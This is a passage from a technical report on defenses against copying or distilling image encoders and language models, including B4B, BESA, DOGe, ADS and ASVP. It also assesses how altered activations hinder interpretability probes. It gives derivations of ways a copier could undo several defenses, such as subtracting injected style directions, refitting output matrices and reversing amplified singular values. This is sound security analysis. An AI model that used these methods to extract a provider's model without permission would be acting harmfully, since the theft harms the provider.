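The noise grows about tenfold with every 13 percentage points of coverage. A user can therefore explore half the space with little added noise, but going from 60% to 80% coverage makes the vectors about 30 times noisier.

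### What B4B did to customers and copiers

Dubiński and colleagues protected an encoder trained on ImageNet that returns 2,048 numbers per image. They judged each copy of the encoder by training a classifier on the copy's embeddings of CIFAR-10 photographs. LAION is a huge collection of images from the web.

| User | Queries | Without defense | With B4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | The CIFAR-10 dataset | 90.41% | 90.24% |
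| Copier, ImageNet images | 50,000 | 65.2% | 35.72% |
| Copier, ImageNet images | 100,000 | 68.1% | 12.01% |
| Copier, LAION images | 100,000 | 64.92% | 40.96% |
| Copier, two accounts | 50,000 each | not tested | 39.56% |
| Copier, six accounts | 16,700 each | not tested | 26.62% |

The defense barely reduced the customer's accuracy but lowered the copies' accuracy by between 24 and 56 percentage points. Fixed noise could not match this, because noise strong enough to bring the 50,000-query copy down to 36.32% also reduced the customer's accuracy to 65.11%. The copies did better on easier images. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, the 100,000-query copy still reached 69.63%, compared with 89.0% without the defense.

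The fall to 12.01% overstates the protection, because the copier in that test trained on every vector it received. The noise rises as an account fills more buckets, so the early vectors are much cleaner than the late ones. A copier that discarded the second half of the data would still score about 35.72%. The two-account figure, 39.56%, is a fairer estimate of what a moderately careful copier can get with ImageNet images. Dubiński and colleagues also don't report how well the copier would have done by training an encoder on the same images without the company's vectors, so the tests can't show whether copying still gave it an advantage.

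The defense may barely affect a copier who needs few queries. Each query fills at most one bucket, so 2,500 queries cover at most 61% of the space, and the noise stays below 0.04. These figures are also calculated from the formula, not measured in an experiment. In Dubiński and colleagues' comparison, a constant noise of 0.1 lowered a copy's accuracy by only 0.3 points. *Refine, Discriminate and Align* used 2,500 queries to copy a small encoder trained on CIFAR-10, and the copy kept 84% of the original's accuracy on that dataset. An ImageNet encoder is harder to copy, so someone would have to test this attack against B4B directly.

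The copier might also remove the noise by sending the same image repeatedly and averaging the results. If the provider draws new noise for every query, averaging 100 responses would cut the noise from 1 to 0.1. The repeats don't raise the coverage because they fall into the same bucket. Doing this for 100,000 images would take ten million queries, which would cost $32,000 at the $3.20 per thousand that Clarifai charged. The provider could prevent this by always returning the same noisy vector for the same image.

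Two of the paper's numbers call for caution. The customer's 90.24% and its margin of error are identical to those Dubiński and colleagues report for a test without noise. Noise of 0.0002 should make no visible difference, so the figure is plausible, but it isn't separate evidence that the noise was harmless. The paper also reports that customers' accuracy drops to the level of guessing at a noise of about 0.5, but in its comparison with fixed noise, a customer still had 65.11% accuracy at a noise of 10. A provider would in any case have to recalibrate the noise for its own encoder. For a second encoder, DINO, whose vectors are about a thousand times longer, Dubiński and colleagues had to raise $\alpha$ from 1 to 1,000.

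### Keeping accounts apart

A copier can try to stay below the threshold by splitting the images among several accounts. B4B counters this by applying a different random transformation to the vectors it returns to each account. The transformation can shuffle a vector's entries, insert constants, turn the vector into a string of zeros and ones, or multiply the vector $r$ by a matrix $A$ and add an offset $b$ (an affine transformation).

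An affine transformation costs a customer little as long as $A$ is invertible. If a classifier on the original vectors uses the weights $w$, then

$$w\cdot r=\big(A^{-\top}w\big)\cdot\big(r'-b\big),\qquad r'=Ar+b$$

so another linear classifier works equally well on the transformed vectors. A single student can absorb the transformation in a similar way, so it only gets in the way of someone who wants to combine accounts. The conversion to zeros and ones was hardest for a copier to undo but cost the customer the most, lowering CIFAR-10 accuracy to 88.78%.

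To combine two accounts, the copier sends the same images through both and learns a mapping from one set of vectors to the other. Dubiński and colleagues used 10,000 shared images per account. Their total budget was 100,000 queries, so each additional account left less usable data, and they point out that ten accounts would leave none.

That conclusion depends on the figure of 10,000. Without noise, each account's vectors are an affine function of the other's, and 2,049 shared images in general position are enough to determine an affine function of 2,048 numbers exactly. Noise raises the number of images needed, but accounts with low coverage get hardly any noise. If 3,000 shared images were enough, a copier with ten accounts would still have about 73,000 usable vectors. This estimate is derived mathematically, and nobody has tested it against B4B.

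*Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (2026), a paper on controlling access to document search systems, warns more generally that fixed transformations of embeddings can be learned from matching pairs. It adds that other methods can align two embedding spaces without any pairs, in which case the copier would need no shared images.

### A researcher looks like a copier

B4B assumes that legitimate users work on narrow tasks. Dubiński and colleagues found that photographs of 118 dog breeds had more coverage than CIFAR-10 but less than all of ImageNet, so a customer with a more varied subject comes closer to the penalty. When they lowered the coverage that triggers the full penalty to 30%, the CIFAR-10 customer's accuracy dropped to 88.1%.

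A researcher who trains a sparse autoencoder doesn't fit the assumption. The autoencoder is supposed to find the features a model uses across everything it does, so the researcher needs activations from text on as many subjects as possible. With one activation vector per token, a hundred documents of 1,000 tokens yield 100,000 vectors from a single layer, as many as the largest theft in the B4B tests. Most sparse autoencoders train on far more. If the documents were varied, the researcher would soon reach the coverage at which the noise is strongest.

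The noise depends only on which buckets an account has filled, so a researcher and a copier who send the same texts get equally damaged vectors. No choice of $\alpha$, $\beta$ or $\lambda$ can separate the two. This is an inference from the formula, and no one has tried B4B on the activations of a language model.

Some research is narrow enough to avoid the penalty. A probe that detects false statements about geography needs activations from only one kind of text, and an evaluator may want to test only a model's knowledge of virology. However, a copier who wants only a model's programming ability would also query a single subject and get almost clean vectors. B4B protects the breadth of an encoder, so it is a sensible choice for a company that sells general-purpose embeddings but less useful to one that mainly worries about losing one valuable skill.

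The provider could give approved researchers a higher threshold, but then a copier would benefit most from getting an approved account, so the protection would depend on the approval process. Dubiński and colleagues also suggest other penalties for high coverage, such as higher prices, forced delays or puzzles that take computing time to solve. These would suit researchers better than noise because the vectors stay exact. But a well-funded copier could also pay or wait, while a small university group might not be able to.

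### Recovering the clean vectors

Copiers can also try to repair the damage. *BESA* (Ren, Liang and colleagues, 2025) adds a repair step before existing attacks. The copier first trains its own encoders, 128 by default, on public images and applies known defenses to their embeddings, producing many pairs of clean and damaged vectors. For each defense, the copier trains one network to recognize the damage and another to undo it. When the real service returns a vector, the recognition networks pick the most likely defense and the matching repair network restores the vector. The student then trains on the restored vectors.

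The table shows how this affected the CIFAR-10 accuracy of copies made with Liu and colleagues' attack. In the last row, the copier had prepared for rounding and truncation but not for noise.

| Defense | Damaged vectors | Repaired vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation | 63.55% | 76.12% |
| Rounding | 64.57% | 77.23% |
| Noise | 62.33% | 78.59% |
| Rounding and noise | 61.91% | 77.05% |
| Noise, not prepared for | 60.66% | 71.24% |

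Ren and colleagues report their largest gain, 24.63 points, on the easy MNIST digits. Against defenses the copier had not prepared for, gains ranged from about 3 to 18 points. Training the repair network for CIFAR-10 took around six hours on two consumer graphics cards, and the copier can reuse it against other encoders.

It is less clear that repair accounts for all of the improvement. Liu and colleagues and Sha and colleagues both found that rounding barely harmed a copy, which would leave almost nothing to recover, yet the gain here was more than 12 points. Ren and colleagues may have rounded more heavily, or the repair networks may have passed on to the student some of what they learned from 128 other encoders. Ren and colleagues' main results also omit the accuracy of a copy made from undamaged vectors, so they don't show how much of the lost accuracy the method recovered. Separately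 trained encoders don't arrange their vectors' entries in the same order, so it is also hard to see how a network trained on other encoders could reconstruct the entries that truncation deleted.

Ren and colleagues motivate the attack by saying that these defenses work well and that many providers use them. As evidence, they cite a test by Liu and colleagues in which poisoning reduced a copy's accuracy from 78.12% to 42.07%. The same setting reduced the customer's accuracy from 79.69% to 49.49%, so providers would be unlikely to adopt it. Breaking such a defense is weak evidence that the attack would work against defenses customers might accept.

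Ren and colleagues did not test B4B, which they class as a detection method. They concede that detection could hamper their attack, but argue that repair still works if the provider returns disturbed vectors instead of refusing to answer. B4B does return disturbed vectors, but its noise changes in strength as an account's coverage grows, and each account has its own transformation, so the copier would need more varied examples to train a repair network. Ren and colleagues recommend limits on how often each user can query, combined with tools that look for abnormal behavior.

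### Newer defenses

*ADAGE* (Xu, Boenisch and Dziedzic, 2025), the closest successor to B4B, protects graph neural networks, which process networks of connected items such as people or bank transactions. It counts communities instead of hash buckets, where a community is a group of items densely connected to one another. The provider assigns each query to the nearest community in its training data and distorts the answers more as an account reaches a larger share of the communities. The method works on labels, embeddings and the two-dimensional maps used to visualize embeddings.

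Xu and colleagues report that the defense worked on six datasets and against three kinds of adaptive attacker, and that it made copying impossible without hurting ordinary use. Boenisch and Dziedzic worked on both this defense and B4B, and both methods assume that ordinary users have narrow interests. The paper's examples of such users are an advertiser interested in a group of similar people and a bank looking for fraud in local transaction patterns. A scientist who wanted to understand the whole network would again have to query broadly, in this case across most of its communities.

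Recent work on services that sell text embeddings has mostly shifted from preventing copies to proving afterwards that a copy exists. *RegionMarker* (2025) and *Geometry-Aware Localized Watermarking for Copyright Protection in Embedding-as-a-Service* (2026) hide a signal in the embeddings that a student model picks up during training. *Rotation, Scale, and Translation Resilient Black-box Fingerprinting for Intellectual Property Protection* (2025) aims to recognize a copied model even after the copier has rotated, rescaled or shifted its embeddings. A watermark only has to be detectable, so it can disturb the vectors far less than a defense that has to ruin a student's training.

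## Carrying output defenses over to activations and sparse features

B4B and the other encoder defenses alter vectors, while the defenses for language models alter probabilities or text. Whether a language-model defense would also protect activations therefore depends on where in the model it acts.

### Where each defense acts

After a language model's last layer, the output matrix turns the activation into one logit for each token in the vocabulary, the softmax turns the logits into probabilities, and the model draws a token. While the model produces one token, a change at any stage affects only the stages after it. But the drawn token feeds back into the model, so altered text also changes later activations. The table excludes this effect by assuming that the researcher supplies the text.

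| Defense | What it changes | Activations for a given text |
|---|---|---|
| Nasty teacher, CMI-minimized classifier | The network's weights | Altered to an unknown degree |
| Calibration by reinforcement learning | The model's weights | Altered to an unknown degree |
| Stylistic corruption | Activations, for flagged users | Clean before the altered layer |
| DOGe | The output matrix | Clean |
| Logit matrix, logit adapter | The logits | Clean |
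| ADS, product of experts | The next-token probabilities | Clean |
| PART, trace rewriting, TARS | The finished text | Clean |

Most of these defenses would not protect activations. Those that retrain the model change its activations, but only as a side effect. Zhan and colleagues' calibration, for example, scores a model only on its outputs.

The defense in *DOGe* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2025) leaves a model's activations unprotected because it trains only the output matrix and freezes everything before it. A provider can therefore switch between a normal and a defended matrix without touching the rest of the model. Li and colleagues also recommend the method for open models, whose developers could alter the matrix before release. But anyone who downloads such a model can read its clean activations and replace the matrix. To replace it, they would run ordinary human-written text through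 the model and fit a new linear layer that predicts each next word from the activation before it. The original, undefended matrix was trained on much the same task, so the new one should be close to it. Li and colleagues do not report this attack, which is inferred from the method's design.

Stylistic corruption is the only method in the table that deliberately alters activations. However, Ngo and Chattopadhyay assume that users have "zero visibility" into hidden states, and the defense would be easy to remove if users could see them. They would receive $\tilde a = a + \alpha\lVert a\rVert\hat v$, where $a$ is the clean activation and $\hat v$ is the direction of the style. A copier could send the same text through a flagged and an unflagged account and subtract the results, which would reveal $\alpha\lVert a\rVert\hat v$. With $\alpha$ and $\hat v$ known, the original length $r=\lVert a\rVert$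 of any other activation follows from a quadratic equation:

$$(1-\alpha^2)\,r^2 + 2\alpha\,(\tilde a\cdot\hat v)\,r - \lVert\tilde a\rVert^2 = 0$$

For $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, there is exactly one positive solution, and subtracting $\alpha r\hat v$ recovers the clean activation. Choosing secretly among four styles only requires the copier to learn four directions.

### What nasty training does to the inner layers

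The best evidence on how nasty teachers affect activations is a pair of plots from Ma and colleagues, who compared a normal and a nasty ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They plotted both the 512-entry activation just before the final layer and the logits. The distance between classes was about the same in both networks' activations, but the nasty network's logits had shifted heavily. They concluded that nasty training mainly changes the final layer. If so, a student that matches the nasty teacher's activations would learn almost the same thing as it would from a normal teacher.

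The final layer alone could produce the misleading outputs. Each of the ten classes has an average activation, and if these ten vectors are linearly independent, a linear layer can turn them into any ten sets of logits, including misleading ones. But the plots don't show that this happened. Ma and colleagues made them with t-SNE, which flattens high-dimensional points into two dimensions. It is designed to keep near neighbors together, but it doesn't preserve the distances between clusters. Any accurate classifier also has to keep its classes apart, so two accurate networks will tend to produce similar plots. A student model would learn more from the arrangement within and between the clusters, such as whether a particular cat image lies nearer to the dogs or the trucks, and a two-dimensional plot can't show that reliably.

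The nasty loss updates every weight, so the training procedure gives no reason to expect the inner layers to stay the same. The final layer holds only 5,130 of the network's roughly 11 million parameters. Ma and colleagues also generated images from noise by running a normal and a nasty ResNet-34 in reverse. The nasty network's images contained distortions and false class features. These may reflect changes in the inner layers, but the reverse process also passes through the final layer, so changes there could also have caused them.

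A simple experiment could test whether the defense extends to a nasty teacher's inner layers. It would freeze those layers, fit a new final layer to the true labels, and compare students of this repaired network with students of a normal one. Training a student to match the activations directly would be an even better test. Ma and colleagues trained students only on the teacher's outputs, and Jandial and colleagues also worked from the logits. A brief literature search found no study that trained a student to match a nasty teacher's activations.

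Even a perfect output defense could leave a classifier's activations informative. In a classifier with ten classes and a 512-dimensional final activation, adding a constant to all ten logits doesn't change the probabilities, so they depend on at most nine directions of the activation. The activation can vary in the other 503 or more directions without affecting the probabilities. Two cat images that get identical probabilities from a CMI-minimized teacher could therefore have very different activations. A language model's last activation usually has no such directions, because the vocabulary has far more tokens than the activation has entries.

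### Recomputing the clean probabilities

ADS is a clearer case than the nasty teacher because Savani and colleagues add their scores to the log-probabilities after the model has computed its logits. The last activation and the output matrix therefore still give the clean probabilities. The table shows this for an invented model with an activation of $(2,1)$ and three possible tokens, at a temperature of 1.

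| | Token A | Token B | Token C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row of the output matrix | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Logit | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Clean probability | 24.5% | 9.0% | 66.5% |
| ADS adjustment, $\lambda\hat\Delta$ | 0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| ADS probability | 54.7% | 12.2% | 33.1% |

Someone who gets only text will see token A more than half the time, but someone with the activation can multiply it by the three rows and apply the softmax to find that the teacher gives token C the highest probability. If the provider also returns the ADS probabilities, the copier can divide them by the clean probabilities and take logarithms, which reveals all the scores up to a shared constant. Real models normalize the last activation before multiplying it by the rows, which changes the arithmetic but not the conclusion.

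The provider could keep the output matrix secret. Charnock and colleagues recommend structured access, in which evaluators work through an interface without getting the model's parameters. But logits are a linear function of the last activation, so a copier who has the logits and activations can solve for the matrix. In a model with 4,096 entries per activation, 4,096 independent activations and their logits are enough. If the provider alters the logits it returns, the copier can fit a matrix to ordinary text, as with DOGe. A student can also train directly on the activation, without the matrix.

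Sharing activations would also undermine the removal of reasoning traces, the only output defense that worked well in a broad comparison. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) used Qwen3-14B as the teacher and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the student. Removing the teacher's reasoning trace cut the student's mathematics score from 67.8% to 31.4% but didn't affect its ability to write code. Paraphrasing the teacher's answers barely affected the student, and poisoned data mainly made its conversation less fluent. The copier in these tests did not try to adapt to the defenses.

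A provider that hides the trace but returns its activations would still reveal much of the trace. Each last-layer activation determines the probabilities of the next token, and Zhan and colleagues observe that most tokens in mathematical reasoning are nearly certain given the text so far. A copier could therefore often recover the next token by taking the most likely one. Activations from the first layers reveal even more, because each one begins as a fixed vector for the token at that position. To keep the trace secret, the provider would have to withhold the activations at the trace's positions or alter them heavily.

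### Transformations that a student absorbs

The provider could instead disguise the activations with a secret transformation, as B4B does for each account. A student that matches activations minimizes $\lVert h-Rv\rVert^2$, where $h$ is the teacher's activation, $v$ is the student's and $R$ is the trained projection. Suppose the provider multiplies every activation by an invertible matrix $A$ and returns $Ah$. The student can learn the projection $AR$ instead, and the error becomes

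$$\lVert Ah-ARv\rVert^2=\lVert A(h-Rv)\rVert^2$$

which is zero whenever the original error is zero. The student's own layers don't have to change, and its owner discards the projection after training.

In the three-token example, let $A$ replace the two entries of the activation with their sum and their difference, so that $(2,1)$ becomes $(3,1)$. Changing the output rows to $(0.5,0.5)$, $(0.5,-0.5)$ and $(1,0)$ keeps the logits at 2, 1 and 3. The transformation hides the original coordinates but keeps all the information in the activation.

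A student is usually too small to match the teacher exactly, so $A$ has some effect unless it is a rotation, because it makes some errors count for more than others. The student's owner can remove this effect for any invertible $A$ by rescaling the activations so that they are uncorrelated and vary equally in every direction. After this rescaling, $h$ and $Ah$ differ only by a rotation. A fixed invertible linear change therefore fails as a defense even if the student's owner never learns what it was. To do lasting damage to the student, the provider has to discard directions, which removes them for every user, or apply a change that varies from one input to the next.

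### A test on image-restoration models

The closest published test of an input-dependent change to activations comes from image restoration, where a network sharpens or cleans up pictures. Hu, Zheng and Lyu (2025), in *Defense against Unauthorized Distillation in Image Restoration via Feature Space Perturbation*, altered feature maps, which are the network's activations laid out as grids. Their method, ASVP, splits each map into components, whose strengths are called singular values, and multiplies the largest singular values by 100 or more. It alters only a copy of the map, and the teacher continues with the original, so the teacher's output is unchanged.

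The table shows their results for sharpening images with a ResNet-18 teacher. Each cell gives the signal-to-noise ratio in decibels, followed by the structural similarity to the true image, where 1 means identical.

| Student | No teacher | Normal teacher | ASVP teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 | 31.63 / 0.801 | 31.16 / 0.764 | 28.01 / 0.106 |
| ResNet-18 | 32.07 / 0.831 | 31.94 / 0.824 | 28.04 / 0.142 |
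| SwinIR | 32.37 / 0.851 | 31.98 / 0.838 | 31.05 / 0.706 |
| AGDN | 33.09 / 0.897 | 32.56 / 0.871 | 31.56 / 0.721 |

ASVP harmed every student, some of them severely. But every student also did better without a teacher than with the undefended one, so there was no benefit from distillation for ASVP to remove. Students in other pairings did benefit. With a stronger teacher, X-Restormer, the student AGDN improved slightly, from 33.09 to 33.22 decibels, and ASVP lowered that to 29.89.

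More seriously, a copier could probably reverse ASVP. Suppose a map has singular values of 10, 4, 1 and 0.5, and the defense multiplies the top two by 100. The copier receives values of 1,000, 400, 1 and 0.5, sees the sudden drop after the second, and divides the first two by 100. This restores the original map exactly, because the defense didn't change the components. A copier who didn't know the factor would have to estimate it, perhaps from the values that similar networks produce.

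One of Hu and colleagues' results suggests that their students did not adapt at all. In a haze-removal test, ASVP did the most damage when it amplified 80% or 100% of the singular values, and a student's structural similarity fell from 0.820 to as low as 0.217. But amplifying all the singular values by the same factor just multiplies the whole map by one number, and dividing every map by its average size would have undone that. The students apparently failed because the training targets were hundreds of times too large, which any competent copier would notice.

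Hu and colleagues report that ASVP worked better than noise, dropped channels and deliberately chosen disturbances, but the comparison is uneven. Strong noise lowered the teacher's score from 32.07 to 28.48 decibels, so it was evidently added to the teacher's own computation. Adding it to a copy of the activations would not have lowered the teacher's score, and the noise held the ResNet-9 student to 28.03 decibels, almost exactly the level ASVP achieved. Dropping channels didn't work in either case. The ResNet-9 student scored slightly higher with dropped channels than with no defense.

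The damage also depended on the layer. One student scored 31.98 decibels with clean features, 29.12 with altered features from early layers, 28.45 with those from middle layers and 27.91 with those from late layers. A copier who can choose the layers can therefore avoid some of the damage.

ASVP would not transfer directly to a language model. An activation at one position is a single vector, whose only singular value is its length, so ASVP would only make the vector longer. To do more than that, the provider would have to apply ASVP to a whole passage's activations at once. The two-path design is more useful because it lets the provider return altered activations to researchers without affecting its ordinary customers.

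### An activation version of ADS

The ADS calculation suggests a better way to choose the alteration. The following is a first-order derivation and not a published method. As in ADS, the defender has a proxy student with parameters $\theta$ and a downstream loss $\ell$. The proxy uses its projection to produce $\hat h(\theta)$, a prediction of the teacher's activation $h$. The provider returns $h+d$, and the proxy trains to reduce $\tfrac12\lVert h+d-\hat h(\theta)\rVert^2$. One step of size $\eta$ gives

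$$\theta^{+}=\theta+\eta\,J^{\top}\big(h+d-\hat h\big)$$

where $J$ is the Jacobian, the table of how much each entry of $\hat h$ changes when each parameter changes. With $g=\nabla\ell(\theta)$, the downstream loss changes by approximately

$$\ell(\theta^{+})-\ell(\theta)\approx\eta\,(Jg)\cdot(h-\hat h)+\eta\,(Jg)\cdot d$$

The first term is what the proxy would have gained or lost from the clean activation. The defender controls only the second. Among all disturbances of length $\epsilon$, the one that does the most harm points along $Jg$:

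$$d^{*}=\epsilon\,\frac{Jg}{\lVert Jg\rVert}$$

The defender doesn't need to compute $J$. The vector $Jg$ is the rate at which the proxy's prediction changes as its parameters move along $g$, and two shifted copies of the proxy are enough to estimate it:

$$Jg\approx\frac{\hat h(\theta+\delta g)-\hat h(\theta-\delta g)}{2\delta}$$

The harmful direction therefore runs from the activations of a slightly better proxy toward those of a slightly worse one. The text already exists when the provider alters its activations, so each proxy can process all the positions in one pass. The method should therefore take less compute than ADS, which must rerun its proxies for every new token.

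Suppose the teacher's activation is $(2,1)$ and the proxy predicts $(1.6,1.3)$. With $\delta=0.1$, the worse copy predicts $(1.54,1.38)$ and the better copy $(1.66,1.22)$, so $Jg=(-0.6,0.8)$. The clean activation would lower the loss by $0.48\eta$. A disturbance of length 0.5 in the harmful direction, $(-0.3,0.4)$, adds $0.5\eta$ to the loss. The provider therefore returns $(1.7,1.4)$, which raises the loss by $0.02\eta$. Anyone who tries to recompute the clean probabilities from this activation, using the output matrix from the earlier example, would get 17%, 13% and 70% instead of 24.5%, 9.0% and 66.5%.

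The chosen disturbance's advantage over random noise grows with the number of dimensions in the activation. In 4,096 dimensions, a random disturbance of the same length typically has a component along $Jg$ of about $1/\sqrt{4096} = 1/64$ of its length, and it is as likely to help the proxy as to harm it. On this estimate, the chosen disturbance does about 64 times as much harm in a single step as a typical random one can.

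However, the length of a disturbance is a poor measure of how much it harms legitimate users. In *Function-Consistent Feature Distillation*, Liu, Kan and colleagues (2023) give an example in which a network's final output is $m_1^4+5m_2^2$. Features of $(4,4)$ give 336. Lowering the second feature by one gives 301, but lowering the first by one gives 161. They found the same kind of imbalance in a real image classifier when they moved each image's features a fixed distance in one of 512 random directions. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 dropped by 24.42% when they always chose the direction that changed the output most, and by 10.69% when they chose the one that changed it least.

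The provider could allow for this by giving each disturbance $d$ a penalty $d^{\top}Cd$, where the matrix $C$ gives more weight to directions that affect the output or that researchers are known to study. The most harmful disturbance for a given penalty is then proportional to $C^{-1}Jg$. But to choose $C$, the provider would have to know in advance what the researchers will look for.

### Students the defender did not plan for

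All of this assumes that the real student responds like the proxy. The harm to another student depends on the angle between its harmful direction and the proxy's. If the cosine of that angle is 0.3, the disturbance does 30% of the harm it would do if the two directions matched, and if the cosine is negative, the disturbance helps the student. Two unrelated directions in 4,096 dimensions have a typical cosine of about 1/64, so the method would be no better than noise unless different students share weaknesses.

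Differences in size and layer make this less likely. A student whose activation has 1,024 entries can predict only a 1,024-dimensional slice of the teacher's 4,096-dimensional space at any point in training. Any part of the disturbance outside that slice changes the projection but not the student's own layers. The copier can also pair layers unexpectedly, as Romero and colleagues did in matching a student's eleventh layer to a teacher's second. DOGe trains against several proxies at once, and a defender could do the same here by adding up the proxies' $Jg$ vectors. This gives the disturbance with the greatest average harm, but if the proxies disagree strongly, it may do little harm to each.

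A disturbance that works on the first step may also lose its effect as training continues. The student's projection can absorb any part of $d$ that is constant, and usually any part that is a fixed linear function of the activation. Only what remains can keep harming the student, and it is hard to predict how much would remain because $g$ stays the same for every text while $J$ changes.

The copier could also learn to remove the disturbance. If the provider always returns the same altered vector for the same text, then $d$ is a fixed function of the text. A copier who gets some clean activations, perhaps from an earlier release or a researcher with fuller access, could train a network to subtract it. Savani and colleagues point out the same weakness in static output defenses. If the provider instead picks the direction at random each time, the disturbance averages out. Keeping the direction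 and varying only the strength doesn't help either, because the copier can still find the direction by averaging.

Even without clean activations, the copier might be able to filter out much of the disturbance. One of the losses in function-consistent distillation passes the teacher's activation through a small trainable adapter into the student's later layers, and trains the result to match the teacher's output. If the activations were altered, this training would tend to make the adapter keep whatever helps predict that output and ignore the rest. Liu, Kan and colleagues designed the method to improve ordinary distillation and did not test it against a defense.

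Matching activations is also usually only one stage of training, and a company copying a language model would probably add reinforcement learning. Javaheri and colleagues found that reinforcement learning erased most of the damage from ADS in a small Qwen student but not in a Llama student, so it is hard to predict how well a defense on activations would survive it. A cautious copier can also train a second student on text alone and drop the activations if they don't help. The defense can therefore remove the advantage of having activations, but it can't make such a copier worse off than a competitor who has only the text.

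Two literature searches found no published test of an antidistillation defense on a language model's activations, though neither was exhaustive. A useful test would need at least four student models, trained on text alone, on text with clean activations, on text with altered activations, and on altered activations that the student's owner has tried to repair. The comparison between the first two matters most, because if clean activations add little to what a student learns from text, a company has little reason to alter them. A fifth student, trained on activations with random noise of the same size as the alterations, would show whether the calculated direction of the alterations makes any difference.

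### Dropping, rounding and falsifying sparse features

A provider could return sparse features instead of full activations, which cuts the amount of data a great deal. Suppose a sparse autoencoder has 65,536 features, of which 50 are active on a given token, and the provider gives each strength in 8 bits. The number of bits needed to specify which features are active and how strongly is

$$\log_2\binom{65{,}536}{50}+50\times 8\approx 586+400=986$$

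The table compares this with other possibilities.

| Data returned for one token | Bits |
|---|---|
| Activation with 4,096 entries of 16 bits | 65,536 |
| 50 active features, 8-bit strengths | 986 |
| 50 active features, 2-bit strengths | 686 |
| 50 active features, no strengths | 586 |
| 10 strongest features, 8-bit strengths | 218 |
| The token itself, from a vocabulary of 100,000 | 17 |

The features take up about 1.5% as many bits as the activation, but a student may learn far more than 1.5% as much from them, and counting bits can't show how much. A CIFAR-10 label carries at most 3.3 bits, yet labels alone were enough to train Ma and colleagues' ResNet-18 to 95.13% accuracy. A sparse autoencoder is also meant to keep the most important parts of an activation, and many of the bits it discards may be redundant. Features could even be easier to learn from than raw activations, because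 each entry is closer to a single concept. But the autoencoder never rebuilds the activation exactly, and some of what it misses may be useful to a student.

If the provider also releases the decoder, the copier can use it to rebuild approximate activations from the features. For last-layer features, multiplying those activations by the output matrix gives approximate next-token probabilities, so ADS would be as easy to bypass as before. The provider can keep the decoder secret, but because the decoder is a linear function of the features, anyone who has features and activations for enough of the same texts can estimate it.

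Dropping features removes information without adding anything false. The provider could keep only the strongest few features for each token or withhold the same chosen features from everyone. If the student's owner knows which features are always withheld, they can leave those entries out of the loss. If the list is secret, the student learns to predict that those features are always zero, which mostly affects a prediction layer that the owner discards after training. Other features that tend to be active at the same time may also carry much of the missing information. Still, Jiang's results suggest that withholding data can work when it removes something a student can't get elsewhere, as withholding the reasoning trace did for mathematics. The provider would have to find out which features carry such information, and they may well be the ones that interest researchers.

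Rounding the strengths is likely to do less. Even if the provider removes the strengths, 586 of the 986 bits remain, because most of the information is in which features are active. Milder rounding makes each strength slightly too high or too low, and if these errors are spread evenly, they average out in training as random noise does.

A provider willing to falsify features has more options, but the simplest, shuffling the features, fails. Putting the entry for "legal language" under the number and label for "flattery" would mislead a person who reads the labels, but the student would learn just as well because a shuffle is an invertible linear transformation. Adding false features at random does a little more harm, but it raises the average value of each entry by a tiny amount that the student's prediction layer can absorb.

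Choosing the false entries with a proxy could do more. If $\hat f(\theta)$ is the proxy's prediction of the features and $J_f$ its Jacobian, changing feature $j$ by an amount $d_j$ adds approximately

$$\eta\,(J_f\,g)_j\,d_j$$

to the downstream loss. This follows from the same argument as the activation version of ADS. If the provider is willing to falsify five entries by the same amount, it should pick the five where $(J_f\,g)_j$ is furthest from zero, raising the positive ones and lowering the negative ones. It can't lower a feature that is already zero, and nearly all of them are, so most of the changes would be false additions.

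Falsely added features could be easier to detect than a small shift in an activation. A feature for maritime law in a cake recipe looks wrong to anyone who checks its label against the passage, as do the stray words that ADS puts into text. A copier could have a language model make that check, or discard combinations of features that almost never occur together in the rest of the data. The provider could add only plausible features, such as one for commercial law in a passage about criminal law, but training on nearly correct features may not harm the student model much.

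## What altered activations cost interpretability research

A provider can alter the activations it shows to researchers by adding random noise, rounding the numbers, applying a secret transformation such as a rotation, or adding a perturbation calculated to harm a student model. How much this hinders the researcher depends on the alteration and the analysis. No published study seems to have measured this effect for an antidistillation defense. The best evidence comes from researchers who altered activations or models for other reasons, such as saving storage or protecting privacy.

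### Probes

Suppose the activations of true and false statements differ along one direction. The two class averages lie 2 apart, and the statements in each class spread around their average with a standard deviation of 0.5. The best threshold lies halfway, two standard deviations from each average, so a probe classifies 97.7% of statements correctly. If the provider adds noise with a standard deviation of 1, the total spread grows to $\sqrt{0.25+1}=1.12$. The threshold is then only 0.89 standard deviations from each average, and accuracy falls to about 81%:

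$$\text{accuracy}=\Phi\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{0.5^2+\sigma^2}}\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, and $\Phi(z)$ is the area under the standard normal curve to the left of $z$.

Random noise averages out over many samples, for a researcher as well as for a student model, so the researcher can still find the right direction by averaging the activations for many statements of each class. If the provider publishes the noise's strength, the researcher can also subtract its variance from the measured variance, $1.25-1=0.25$, and infer that the probe would reach 97.7% accuracy on clean activations. But the probe's classification of any single statement remains unreliable, which is a serious problem if it has to flag individual lies.

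The student usually has far more samples to average over than a researcher does. It can train on millions of unlabelled tokens, while a researcher may have only 1,000 labelled statements of each kind. The table shows the effect on a simple probe that uses the line between the two class averages. The figures come from a calculation, not an experiment, and assume activations with 4,096 entries and the same spread and noise in every direction.

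| Labelled statements per class | Clean data throughout | Noisy data throughout | Trained on noisy data, tested on clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 94.8% | 68.2% | 85.5% |
| 10,000 | 97.4% | 78.8% | 96.3% |
| 100,000 | 97.7% | 81.1% | 97.6% |

A researcher with the smallest dataset would get 68% accuracy and might conclude that the model barely represents truth. A probe restricted to fewer directions could do better, but only if the researcher had a way to choose them.

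Rounding activations can have almost no effect on probe accuracy, depending on how the values are scaled first. Yeung (2026), in *How Small Can We Go?*, trained probes for sentiment and news topics on stored activations, before and after compression. Rescaling each entry to a common range and rounding it to 4 bits changed accuracy by about 0.1 points at most. When Yeung instead used one scale for each whole vector, accuracy fell by 6.1 points on sentiment and 5.5 on news topics. A few entries are much larger than the rest, which makes the rounding step too coarse for the smaller ones. For example, if a vector contains 70, 3 and −4 and the largest value sets a step of 10, the researcher receives 70, 0 and 0.

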